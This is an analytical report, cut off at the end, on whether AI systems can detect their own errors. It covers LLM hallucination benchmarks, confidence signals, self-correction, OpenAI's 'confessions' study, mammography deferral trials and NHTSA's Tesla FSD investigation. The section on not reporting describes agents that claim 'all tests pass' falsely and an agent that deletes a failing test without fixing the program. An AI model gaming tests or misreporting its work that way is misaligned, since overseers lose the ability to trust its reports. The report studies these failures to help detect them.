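In November 2025, the best model on the original benchmark scored only slightly above zero, and all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one. Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had the lowest hallucination rate, at a little over a quarter. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was more than three times as high. Ten months later, Google's Argon had a hallucination rate of 15% on the original questions. Google's models went from guessing nearly always to guessing seldom, which suggests that guessing depends heavily on how a developer trains a model.

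Other developers' newer models guess more. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 50% in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra was second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

A model's hallucination rate can rise even when it gives no more wrong answers, because the denominator leaves out correct answers. Suppose Fable 5.1 learned the answers to 50 of the 100 questions it now declines. It would have 730 correct answers, the same 220 wrong ones, and 50 refusals. Its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 81%, although users would be better off. The number of wrong answers per 1,000 questions, together with the number declined, would be a better basis for a limit in a contract.

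Wrong answers increased from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. On the older questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6% for Fable 5, and 67.2% and 72.6% for Fable 5.1. Per 1,000 questions, Fable 5.1 gave 18 more correct answers and 18 more wrong ones, so the net score stayed level. It attempted 93.4% of the questions. Out of every 1,000, it declined only 66 but failed to answer 328 correctly.

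The rate also depends on which questions are asked. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones, and revised those that were ambiguous or had errors. Argon's rate fell from 15% to 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's fell only from 51% to 50%. Faulty questions could explain part of this difference, because they distort the figures most for a model that seldom errs. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 30 questions in 1,000, and every model loses a point on each. A model with 21 real errors would appear to have 51, while a model with 220 would appear to have 250, an increase of only 14%. Whatever the cause, rates from the two versions can't be compared.

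A developer could also have trained a model on the public questions, but the results show little sign of this. Across 86 models, scores on public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated (0.991) and differed by 0.2 points on average. A developer could still have trained a model to decline short, obscure factual questions in general. Such training would legitimately lower the rate on this test, but it might help less with a long report in which one sentence out of 200 is invented.

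Developers now have some reason to train models to abstain when they don't know the answer, because avoiding hallucination on these questions counts for 5% of the company's overall ranking, alongside 10% for accuracy.

### Questions that have no answer

Every AA-Omniscience question has a correct answer that somebody knows. Users can also ask questions that nobody could answer as asked. Some leave out necessary information, such as the starting day in "A box of tablets lasts until Friday if I take two a day. How many are left if I take three?" Others rest on a false premise or concern something science hasn't settled. Unanswerable questions like these come closer to the cases the US memo's duty covers.

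*AbstentionBench* (2025) tests models on questions that can't be answered, such as one about tablets that omits the starting day. Its subtitle gives the main result: *Reasoning LLMs Fail on Unanswerable Questions*. Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. A plausible reason why the extra thought may not help them notice a missing starting day is that their training problems nearly always have an answer, and they earn their reward by producing it. In such training, a model can sometimes earn the reward by assuming that the tablets began on Monday, but never by pointing out that the day is missing.

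The models in that test date from 2025 or earlier. The size of the effect may be quite different now, given how much Google's models changed on factual questions in a year. Argon ran with high reasoning effort in the AA-Omniscience results, so a model can reason extensively and still abstain, at least when it doesn't know a fact. Those results don't show whether Argon would notice the missing day, because recognising an unfamiliar name is a different task from recognising an incomplete problem.

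### Stated confidence, disagreement and internal activity

A refusal is a yes-or-no signal whose threshold the developer has built in. An operator who wants to choose the threshold needs a score, which they can get from a language model in several ways.

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask, "How sure are you, from 0 to 100?" The model produces the number the same way it produces the rest of its text, so nothing guarantees that it matches how often the model is right. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) asked people and models for such estimates before and after a set of tasks. People who have just done badly usually lower their estimate, but some of the models did not. This is a serious weakness for a safety rule that relies on such estimates, because a model that has just failed repeatedly should report low confidence.

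A second approach ignores what the model writes about itself and measures whether its answers agree. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) call their version semantic entropy. It works as follows:

1. Ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words.
2. Group the answers that mean the same, so that "Smith" and "The mayor was John Smith" count as one.
3. Calculate −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, where p_i is the share of answers in group i.

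Suppose a model is asked ten times who was mayor of a town in 1931 and gives four different names, which appear four, three, two and one times. The entropy of these answers is about 1.85 bits. If all ten answers name the same person, the entropy is zero. Answers are grouped by meaning because a model can phrase the same answer in ten ways, and a measure based on wording alone would count those differences as doubt.

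The third approach is a probe, a small classifier that takes as input a list of numbers h from inside the network as the network answers. It computes a weighted sum w·h + b and converts this into a probability that the answer is correct. Researchers find the weights w using answers that people have marked right or wrong. A probe adds little computation because the network calculates h anyway, whereas generating ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as generating one.

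#### Errors that a model repeats

Disagreement between samples can't reveal an error that the model makes every time, such as a popular misconception from its training texts. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next.

Many errors recur on some attempts but not all. If a model independently gives the same wrong answer with probability r on each attempt, the probability that ten attempts all give it is r¹⁰. For r = 0.7 that is about 3%, so the samples will nearly always include some disagreement, which is a sign of doubt. For r = 0.95 it is 60%. Taking 20 samples would reduce that to 36% but require twice the computation. For r = 1, taking more samples doesn't help, because they all give the same wrong answer.

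Repeated errors therefore limit the detection rate. If a model makes 200 errors and repeats 80 of them identically, a monitor based on disagreement can catch at most 120, or 60%, however low its threshold.

Stated confidence could still flag these errors, since a model could give the same wrong answer ten times and attach 40% to it each time. But the model would need some source of doubt other than disagreement among its answers. A probe has the best chance in principle, because the activity behind a repeated error may differ from the activity behind a true answer, and the probe can learn the difference from labelled examples. Those examples provide the marked errors that Karbasi and colleagues' theorem requires. But if the model absorbed the misconception from thousands of texts in the same way as it absorbed the facts, there may be no difference to find.

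| Signal | What it needs | An error that changes between attempts | An error repeated every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | One extra question | Caught if the number drops | Caught only if the model doubts a stable answer |
| Disagreement between samples | Several answers to each question | Usually caught | Missed |
| Probe on internal activity | Access to the network and labelled answers | Caught if the activity differs | Caught if the activity differs |

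Like other trained monitors, probes may also fail on questions unlike their labelled examples, so a probe trained on geography questions isn't guaranteed to work on medical ones. A government agency that rents a model over the internet usually can't see the model's internal activity, so it would depend on the vendor to run the probe.

### Checking finished work

A model can also check a finished answer for mistakes. Huang and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) by asking models to review and revise their own solutions with no outside information about whether the solutions were right. They also pointed out that some earlier work had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising, which meant that the experimenter detected the errors and the model only had to repair them.

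A little arithmetic shows why unaided review can do harm. Suppose a share a of the answers is correct. The review repairs a share f of the wrong answers and spoils a share s of the correct ones. It raises accuracy only if

(1 − a) × f > a × s

If a model is right 90% of the time, reviewing its answers raises its accuracy only if the share of wrong answers fixed is more than nine times the share of correct answers spoiled. Out of 1,000 answers, a review that fixes 30% of the 100 wrong ones but spoils 5% of the 900 correct ones gains 30 and loses 45. For a model that is right half the time, the same review would fix 150 of the 500 wrong answers and spoil only 25 of the 500 correct ones. As with other monitors, a better system needs a more selective check, because most of the answers being checked are already right.

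Developers have since trained models to correct their own answers. Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), for example, did this with reinforcement learning. Current reasoning models also review steps before they give an answer, so their first answer already includes some self-correction. That makes the 2023 result hard to apply to them.

Many current systems also get outside feedback. A coding agent is a language model that can run commands as well as write text. It can run the program it has written, and a crash is evidence that doesn't depend on the model's opinion of its work. Legal work can't be tested this way, but it can be partly checked against the source documents. One benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey checks every piece of work against the documents the model had, so the model doesn't have to find its own fabrications. Work that contains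 a serious fabrication gets no credit, even if it meets all the other criteria.

Models leave many errors uncorrected even when they get outside feedback. According to Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Carbon completed 64% of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. It scored 51% on a test of whether a project's maintainer would accept the agent's code, since a program can run perfectly and still do something the maintainer doesn't want.

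Missing content is especially hard to check for. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about software because it was more likely to leave out key facts. Like a pedestrian that an object detector fails to mark, an omitted fact leaves nothing in the output for the model or a reader to doubt, so a reviewer has to know what the answer should have included.

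A model that is good at admitting when it doesn't know a fact won't necessarily complete its work either. Argon, which has a very low hallucination rate, met 65% of the requirements in a test of office tasks such as writing memos and building spreadsheets, the highest share Artificial Analysis had recorded by September 2026. The score doesn't measure how many of the unmet requirements Argon pointed out to the user.

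### Not noticing and not reporting

Agents often end a task with a message such as "Done, all tests pass". When the message is false, the agent may have missed the failure, or noticed it and left it out. The user sees the same message either way. Better checking helps with failures the agent missed, and training the model to report honestly helps with those it noticed but left out.

Ordinary agent benchmarks don't measure whether an agent admits ignorance or finds its own mistakes. An agent that completes 64 of 100 tasks and reports the other 36 as unfinished gets the same score as one that completes 64 and reports success on all 100. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to record each agent's closing message and compare it with an independent test of the result. The useful measure is the share of failed tasks that the agent reports as successes, which is 0% for the first agent and 100% for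 the second.

OpenAI's study of "confessions", published in December 2025, trained a model to report its own failures. After its main answer, the model wrote a second text about whether it had followed its instructions and where it had fallen short. The reward for this second text depended only on its honesty, so the model could admit to a shortcut without losing the reward for the answer that contained it. The method is meant to remove the incentive to hide a failure that the model can already identify.

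A miss rate for such confessions can be a share of all tests or a share of the tests in which the model broke its instructions. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 200 of 1,000 tests and confesses in 160 of them. It conceals or overlooks the violation in the other 40, which are 4% of all tests but 20% of the violations. Only the second figure corresponds to the detection rate that a safety rule would need. The first falls when the model misbehaves less often, even if it is no more likely to confess when it does.

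Confessions should work best for actions the model has taken. If an agent was told to fix a program and instead deleted the test that the program failed, the deletion is in the record of its actions, and the agent can report it. If a chatbot has invented a mayor's name, no record shows that the name was invented, and the chatbot can't confess to an error it has no sign of, however strongly training rewards honesty.

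If a model identifies a mistake in its work when asked about it afterwards, that doesn't show that it had already noticed the mistake when it made its false report. The question prompts a new check, and the model may have found the mistake only then. The model's internal activity recorded before the question would be stronger evidence. If a probe can detect the error in that activity at the time of the false report, the information was present in the model but missing from the report. Even then, the information may have played no part in producing the report.

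A duty to disclose can achieve more when an error leaves some trace in the model. A contract can penalise an agent's developer for false success messages, which gives the developer a reason to train the agent to report honestly. The penalty does much less about errors that leave no trace, except by encouraging the developer to add outside checks.

### The objection that models can't determine what is true

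Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, argued that the US memo requires something language models can't do. On this view, the models reflect patterns in their training text and don't analyse accuracy when they respond, so "there is no mechanism for LLMs to determine factuality". Hickok, whose organisation campaigns for safeguards in government AI, added that developers design the models to keep users engaged rather than to acknowledge uncertainty.

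If "determine factuality" means comparing a statement with the world, the objection is correct for a model that works from its training alone. Such a model cannot consult the town's records. When its training texts repeat the same falsehood, it has no independent source to check them against, which is why repeated errors are so hard to catch.

A web search provides such a source but doesn't remove the problem. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about "MCP" (Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software). A model that doesn't know the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful. The model needs some knowledge to search for the right term, and it has to recognise that it should search at all.

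Argon's results show that something inside a model can distinguish what it has learned from what it is making up. Argon declined about half of the questions and was right on 96% of the rest, which would be practically impossible if its refusals were unrelated to correctness. Patterns in text can carry information about reliability. For example, a name that appeared in thousands of training documents may leave a different trace in the model from one that appeared once, and a developer can train the model to decline when the trace is faint.

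Hickok could reply that this signal measures familiarity rather than truth. That seems fair, and it implies that the signal should fail on widespread misconceptions, which are familiar but false. But the memo's duty is to acknowledge uncertainty, and a signal of familiarity is enough for that in many cases. People can likewise admit that they don't know a mayor's name because they have never heard it, without checking any records.

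The remark about engagement fits some models better than others. Hallucination rates among leading models range from 4% to 69%, so developers largely decide whether a model guesses or declines to answer. A contractual duty is therefore more reasonable than the objection implies, because vendors can take steps to meet it.

Hickok's criticism of the evidence is harder to answer. The memo lets vendors evaluate their own models and choose the benchmarks, and Hickok notes that companies can optimise their models for popular benchmarks. A vendor could truthfully advertise Fable 5.1's 68% accuracy, the highest listed, without mentioning that the model answers more than one question in five incorrectly. An agency that compared only accuracy would rank the model 20 points above Argon, which makes about a tenth as many errors.

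## Clinical studies: passing uncertain scans to a doctor

Software that reads medical scans can pass a doubtful case to a doctor, whereas a chatbot that declines a question may leave the user with no answer. Medicine also has unusually good records of who was right, so it offers the closest real-world test of selective prediction.

Breast screening suits such a test particularly well. In Germany, two radiologists independently read every mammogram (a breast X-ray). If either finds something suspicious, a consensus meeting decides whether to recall the woman for more tests, and a biopsy can then show whether she has cancer. If every reader misses a tumour, it may still be found before the woman's next screening, in which case it is called an interval cancer.

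In the basic design, software gives each mammogram a score between 0 and 1 for how suspicious it looks, and the researchers set two thresholds. The software alone classifies scans below the lower threshold as normal and scans above the upper one as suspicious. A radiologist reads the scans in between. The researchers then count the cancers missed, the healthy women flagged and the scans that no radiologist had to read.

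### Simulations on old mammograms

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) tested this design retrospectively on scans from the German screening programme. Vara, a Berlin company that sells such software, funded the study and employed several of the researchers. The researchers set the lower threshold so that 97% of cancers in a tuning set scored above it, and the upper threshold so that 98% of normal scans scored below it. The hardest test used 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two screening sites that had supplied no training data.

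The table applies the results from those two sites to 10,000 women, assuming 60 of them have cancer. The flagged women would go to the consensus meeting, which would clear many of them.

| First reading | Cancers missed | Healthy women flagged | Scans a radiologist reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 8 | 656 | 10,000 |
| Software alone | 9 | 865 | 0 |
| Software with referral | 6 | 567 | About 3,700 |

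The software was less accurate than a radiologist when it had to decide every case, but the combination was more accurate than either.

These figures also give a rough detection rate for the software's own errors. With a single threshold set to match the radiologists, the software missed 14% of the cancers in the tuning set. Only 3% of them scored below the lower of the two thresholds, so referral caught about 11 of every 14 misses, or 79%. The software also referred nearly a third of the normal scans that it would have cleared correctly.

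A major limitation of the study is that it includes only cancers that the screening programme found. Double reading therefore has a sensitivity of 100% by definition. The data leave out any tumour that both radiologists and the software missed, even though such a miss would be the most complete silent failure.

A Dutch study included some of those tumours. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes how Sarah Verboom and colleagues retrospectively analysed 41,469 examinations of 15,522 women in Utrecht. The women had 332 cancers found at screening and 34 interval cancers. The researchers used half the data to choose thresholds and the other half to test them.

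Their software produced a measure of uncertainty alongside its cancer score. The measure that worked best was the entropy of the score for the most suspicious region, which is highest when the software rates "cancer" and "no cancer" as equally likely. If the entropy was above a threshold, two radiologists read the scan as usual. Otherwise the software alone decided whether to recall the woman.

The software decided 38% of the examinations. Together, the software and doctors found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for ordinary double reading, and recalled about as many women. On the examinations it classified as certain, the software separated cancers from normal scans with an area under the curve of 0.96. On the others it was 0.87, so the uncertainty measure identified scans on which the software was less reliable. Women with dense breasts, in which tumours are harder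 to see, were more likely to get an uncertain result.

According to *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy*, a trade-press summary, sorting by the cancer score alone would have left 91.1% of examinations for the radiologists, compared with 61.9% with the uncertainty measure. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the score-only version could clear scans but not recall anyone.

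Among the cancers found at screening, the software would have classified one as normal with high confidence. It was an early, non-invasive cancer in a 52-year-old woman, and the first of her two radiologists had also read the scan as normal. The test set contained only about 77 cancers in examinations classified as certain. The software's sensitivity on these was 85.4% and the radiologists' was 88.9%, a difference of about three cancers, which is too small to show which is better.

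### Live screening programmes

In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied the German design in routine practice. The prospective study covered 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. It was not randomised, and radiologists chose for each examination whether to use Vara's software. After adjustment for that choice, screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, while recall rates were about the same.

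Much of this gain may not come from the software detecting its own failures. The software showed an alert when a radiologist marked a scan as normal but it was confident that the scan was suspicious. These alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses by catching radiologists' errors.

The software tagged 262,055 scans as normal. Radiologists could still read all of them, and they found 45 cancers, which is about one in every 5,800 tagged scans and 1.6% of all the cancers found in the study. These were confident errors, and the researchers know about them only because radiologists were still reading the scans. The true number is probably higher, since cancers that the radiologists also missed will emerge only over two or three years of follow-up.

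Eisemann and colleagues also modelled what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged scans. The programme would still have found 16.7% more cancers than without the software, because the alerts would have helped find more cancers than were missed in the unread scans. It would also have recalled 15% fewer women.

Radiologists may check a scan less carefully once software has tagged it as normal. Those using the software spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged scans and 30 seconds on untagged ones. They found 20 cancers in 154,891 tagged scans, while colleagues without the software found 25 in 107,164, a rate nearly twice as high. This is only weak evidence that the tags led radiologists to miss cancers, because there were few cancers and no random assignment. Both groups also sent about 5% of the tagged scans to a consensus meeting, which is evidence against radiologists becoming less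 vigilant in general.

The newest prospective result comes from a Spanish study in which no radiologist read most of the scans. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) describes a paired trial of 31,000 women that compared ordinary double reading with partly autonomous screening. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto) reports that radiologists in the autonomous arm read only about a third of the examinations. That arm found 15% more cancers, but recalls also rose by nearly 15%. A hospital would save much of its reading time but need some of it for follow-up tests.

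### Risk is different from confidence

Like the Spanish software, the software in the largest randomised trial, which involved 105,934 women in Sweden, sorted scans by the risk of cancer. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read scans with a risk score from 1 to 9, and two read scans that scored 10. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, the software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

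The Swedish trial has the best outcome measure of all these studies because it counted interval cancers. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The trial is good evidence that the software helps radiologists, but it didn't directly test whether the software can detect its own errors, because a radiologist read every scan and the extra reader was assigned to the scans with the highest risk rather than those with the least reliable scores.

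Suppose two scans both get a risk score of 2. One is a normal scan, and the other comes from a new type of machine, so its low score means very little. Sorting by risk treats them the same, but a system that could detect its own unreliability would refer the second to a doctor.

In practice the two ideas overlap. Leibig and colleagues treated a very low suspicion score as confidence that a scan was normal, and the Spanish trial used low scores in much the same way to decide which scans to leave unread. Both studies test whether a low score is safe to act on, but a score of this kind can't show when it is itself wrong.

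### Learning when the doctor is better

A low-confidence case is worth referring only if the doctor is more likely than the software to get it right. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues built this condition into a system called CoDoC, which they described in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022) and in *Nature Medicine* (2023). CoDoC leaves the diagnostic software unchanged. It learns from past cases, using the software's score, the doctors' opinion and the true diagnosis for each.

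For a score at which the software would call the scan normal, the rule works out as follows. Let s be the share of all cancers that have this score and that doctors would catch. Let f be the share of all healthy patients who have this score and whom doctors would wrongly flag. Referring these scans adds s to the sensitivity and subtracts f from the specificity, so CoDoC refers them if

λs > (1 − λ)f

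where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the hospital gives to sensitivity. Suppose λ is 0.5. In one range of scores, doctors would catch 1.4% of all cancers and wrongly flag 0.4% of healthy women, so referral is worthwhile. In a lower range they would catch 0.07% of cancers and wrongly flag 0.6% of healthy women, so the software should decide.

The main test was retrospective and used scans of 25,856 British women, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. Double reading found 67.6% of these cancers. This is far below the figures in the German simulation because the total includes tumours that appeared in the years after the scan. Combining CoDoC with double reading matched that detection rate, cut recalls from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women, and reduced the average number of human readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7.

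The same group also tested the diagnostic software on American patients from a population that was new to it, and its accuracy fell. They then retuned CoDoC on 8,783 local cases, including 139 cancers, and tested it on 8,981 others. The combination matched a single radiologist's cancer detection and reduced recalls from 127 to 96 per 1,000. So referral could compensate for the drop in accuracy, but the researchers needed local diagnoses to set it up, and the software had not detected the change in population itself.

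Leibig and colleagues found that the software remained accurate at two new sites without retuning. However, both sites belonged to the same national programme, and the evaluation covered machines from the same three manufacturers.

In a retrospective test on chest X-rays of 23,954 people screened for tuberculosis in Dhaka, CoDoC improved three of five commercial products but not the other two, which were already much better than the radiologists. Dvijotham and colleagues then gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by fitting its rule to the test cases themselves and allowing up to ten separate ranges of scores for referral, but this barely helped. No rule based on those two products' confidence scores could have picked out enough cases on which the radiologists would do better.

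*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for staging liver scarring that cut the number of scans needing a radiologist by between 73.7% and 92.0%.

### Clearing normal chest X-rays

Many chest X-rays show nothing wrong, which makes them attractive candidates for automation. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* puts the share with a disease or abnormality at between 1% and 20%. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) ask whether British hospitals could report normal X-rays without a human reader. Under this design, the software issues a report only when it classifies an X-ray as normal with high confidence, and a radiologist reads all the others.

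*Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* (Kumar, Patel and colleagues, 2024) evaluated one such product retrospectively on 522 X-rays from an English hospital trust, 458 of them normal. Several of the researchers worked for its manufacturer, Qure.ai. The main measure was the negative predictive value, the share of X-rays cleared by the software that were normal.

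This measure can look reassuring even if the software misses a lot of disease. Suppose a product clears 60% of normal X-rays and wrongly clears 10% of abnormal ones. If 12% of X-rays are abnormal, as in that sample, about 98% of the cleared X-rays are normal. If only 1% are abnormal, the figure rises to 99.8%, although the software still wrongly clears one in ten of them. A safety rule would need to use the share of abnormal X-rays that the software clears by mistake.

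The sample is also small for that purpose. It contained 64 abnormal X-rays, so even a product that cleared none of them could still have a true miss rate of up to 4.6% (at 95% confidence).

The seriousness of a miss matters too. In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*, Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) had three chest radiologists sort findings into five levels, from normal to critical, before running a commercial product on the X-rays. These levels let an evaluator distinguish a product that misses old scars from one that misses a collapsed lung. This study was also retrospective and covered two weeks of X-rays from two Dutch hospitals.

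### Bad pictures and wrong readings

Screening for diabetic eye disease adds a check before the diagnosis. A technician photographs the back of the patient's eye, and the software assesses whether the picture is sharp and well lit and shows enough of the retina. If the picture fails, the technician takes another. If no usable picture is possible, the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist. The FDA's rule for this software, which includes requirements for cameras and operator training, mostly addresses poor image quality.

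Software can reject a bad picture much more easily than it can detect its own wrong reading of a good one. Anyone with a little training can label a photograph as blurred without knowing the diagnosis, and a developer can make thousands more examples by blurring good photographs. Somebody needs the correct diagnosis to label a reading as wrong, and examples of errors become scarcer as the software improves. Blur also usually affects much of the picture, whereas a missed haemorrhage may cover only a few pixels.

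In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) tested how well nine confidence scores separated wrong readings from correct ones. They used six collections of medical images, including retinal photographs, chest X-rays and breast ultrasound scans, all of the kind the network was built for. None of the specialised methods consistently beat plain softmax confidence. Jaeger and colleagues found the same for a wider range of images. Ensembles made the diagnoses more accurate, but they were not consistently better at identifying the remaining errors.

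Every method did better than chance, with an AUROC above 0.75 on every collection, but 0.75 is modest. If the scores of errors and correct readings follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with that AUROC catches only about 54% of the errors while flagging 20% of the correct readings. Bernhardt and colleagues found that, at that false alarm rate, the methods still missed a very high share of the errors on most collections.

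Deferral in mammography looks better than this, despite imperfect uncertainty signals, because the systems could refer a great many scans to doctors, more than a third in the German simulation and 62% in the Dutch one. Their developers had not found a better way to measure uncertainty. Leibig and colleagues put two thresholds on an ordinary score, and in the Dutch study the simpler uncertainty measures did at least as well as the elaborate ones.

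### What a clinic has that a moving car lacks

A breast-screening programme can handle so many referrals because radiologists are already there to read the scans. A referred scan gets the same reading it would have had without the software, so an unnecessary referral takes a little time and does the woman no harm. A driverless car may have nobody on board watching the road. The car would be useless if its software referred 62% of its decisions, and an unnecessary stop in fast traffic can cause a crash.

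Screening also leaves time for a doctor to read the scan. The radiologists in the German programme took a median of 30 seconds over an untagged scan. A car at 60 km/h covers 500 metres in that time, and the EU's formula for emergency braking gives it 1.64 seconds.

The task is also narrow, because the German mammograms show the same four views of women in one age group and the software is used to answer one question. A robotaxi in a city centre has no such limits, though a shuttle on a fixed route has a narrower task.

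Finally, biopsies and follow-up eventually reveal most of the errors, and hospitals can use those results to reset the thresholds, as Dvijotham and colleagues did in the United States. A carmaker has no equivalent way to discover near misses that left no record, so it can't use them to tune the next monitor.

Some driving decisions do resemble referring an uncertain scan to a doctor. A car that has stopped in front of a flooded street or confusing roadworks can send its camera images to a remote operator and has time to wait for an answer. This works only if the car's software has recognised the problem.

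## Crashes, investigations and disengagement reports from vehicles on the road

Since October 2024, the US road safety agency, NHTSA, has been investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software can detect when the car's cameras have no usable view. FSD steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver supervises. This is the clearest field case of failed self-detection, because the alleged defect is the failure to detect the problem.

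### Tesla's detector for impaired cameras

When Tesla began to drop forward radar and rely on cameras alone in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system. This software is meant to detect when the cameras can't see well and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) defines the problem under investigation as the system's failure, in poor visibility, "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately".

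Such a detector can find mud covering the lens with a simple check, because the picture goes dark. Fog is more difficult, because a picture of an empty foggy road may look almost the same as one with a stopped lorry 100 metres ahead. A radar echo from the lorry would conflict with the camera picture, but without radar the software has to estimate from the pictures alone how much they leave out.

| Date | Event |
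|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | Tesla starts moving to cameras alone and introduces the detector |
| 28 November 2023 | A crash with FSD engaged kills one person |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla submits its report of that crash to NHTSA |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla begins developing an update to the detector |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation, citing four crashes |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis of 3,203,754 vehicles, citing nine crashes |
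| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 detailed requests |

The person who died was a pedestrian hit by a 2021 Model Y, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. One of the other eight crashes injured someone.

In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until "immediately before the crash occurred". Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings. In each of those, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so the perception software and the monitor that should have caught its failure both failed on the same stretch of road. Such correlated failures, also seen in the experiments with pairs of detectors, are to be expected when the software and the monitor depend on the same cameras.

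NHTSA's wording covers both missed detections and late warnings, and the agency has not published how many of the nine crashes involved each. The breakdown matters because a detector that misses fog altogether needs better training or another sensor, while one that detects fog too late might only need a lower threshold, which would also cause more false alarms.

A late warning can leave a driver almost no time to slow down before a crash. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h towards a stopped vehicle, and the driver can brake at 7 m/s². Google reported to California in 2015 that its trained test drivers took 0.84 seconds on average to take over. A driver that quick needs the alert about 2.8 seconds before the car would reach the stopped vehicle. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to look up, understand the scene and brake needs it about 4.5 seconds before. If the alert comes only one second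 before, the quick driver still hits the vehicle at 96 km/h.

### Three crashes out of nine

Tesla analysed the nine crashes and told NHTSA that its update to the detector "may have affected" three of them if the cars had had it. By Tesla's analysis, the update would probably not have changed the other six.

This result does not establish a detection rate of one in three. Affecting a crash could mean preventing it or only warning the driver a little earlier. The sample is also small: if the nine crashes were a random draw from all crashes of this kind, three out of nine would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 7% and 70%. And the old detector had failed in all nine, so they contain no information about the occasions on which it had worked.

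In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. The agency is concerned about both the original detector and the updated version. It also thinks the count of nine may be too low, because Tesla said limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly.

None of the nine came from an owner's complaint. Two came from Tesla, and the other seven came from media reports or from the Standing General Order, under which NHTSA requires manufacturers to report certain crashes. The lack of owner complaints may be partly because drivers who hit something in low sun have little reason to blame a warning system they may never have heard of.

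### The requests of July 2026

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) comes closer than any of the vehicle rules to asking for a detection rate. The agency asks for the threshold and the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives for two versions of the detector, which Tesla calls "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". The detection rate and the false alarm rate could be calculated from those counts.

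Other requests go through the chain from fog to driver step by step:

- which conditions reduce the system's ability to project a path, which it recognises, and which it "cannot recognize"
- how long it takes from the moment fog or glare comes into view to recognition, from recognition to an alert, and from the alert to disengagement
- how far the system can detect and classify objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare
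- which confidence value triggers each alert, and whether the driver can swipe the alert away

Missed conditions raise no alarm, so Tesla can answer the request about them reliably only if it has tested the detector on labelled scenes.

NHTSA is also asking for a list of every change since April 2023 meant to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, along with any effect on missed detections. Manufacturers have a reason to raise the detection threshold because drivers notice needless braking at once, but few drivers would notice the system missing more fog until there was an incident.

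Drivers may not react to a failure even when the system detects it. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked why and requested any tests of the effect on drivers. A driver looking at the road might well miss a silent yellow message. But if most alerts were false or trivial, drivers could have learned to ignore a loud red one. Nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can tell which was the case.

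The agency is also examining what drivers expected of FSD. It quotes 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether each implies that the system is more capable than it is. In the agency's view, the drivers in the nine crashes may not have realised that conditions had impaired FSD, or that it was up to them to intervene.

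### Tesla's reply

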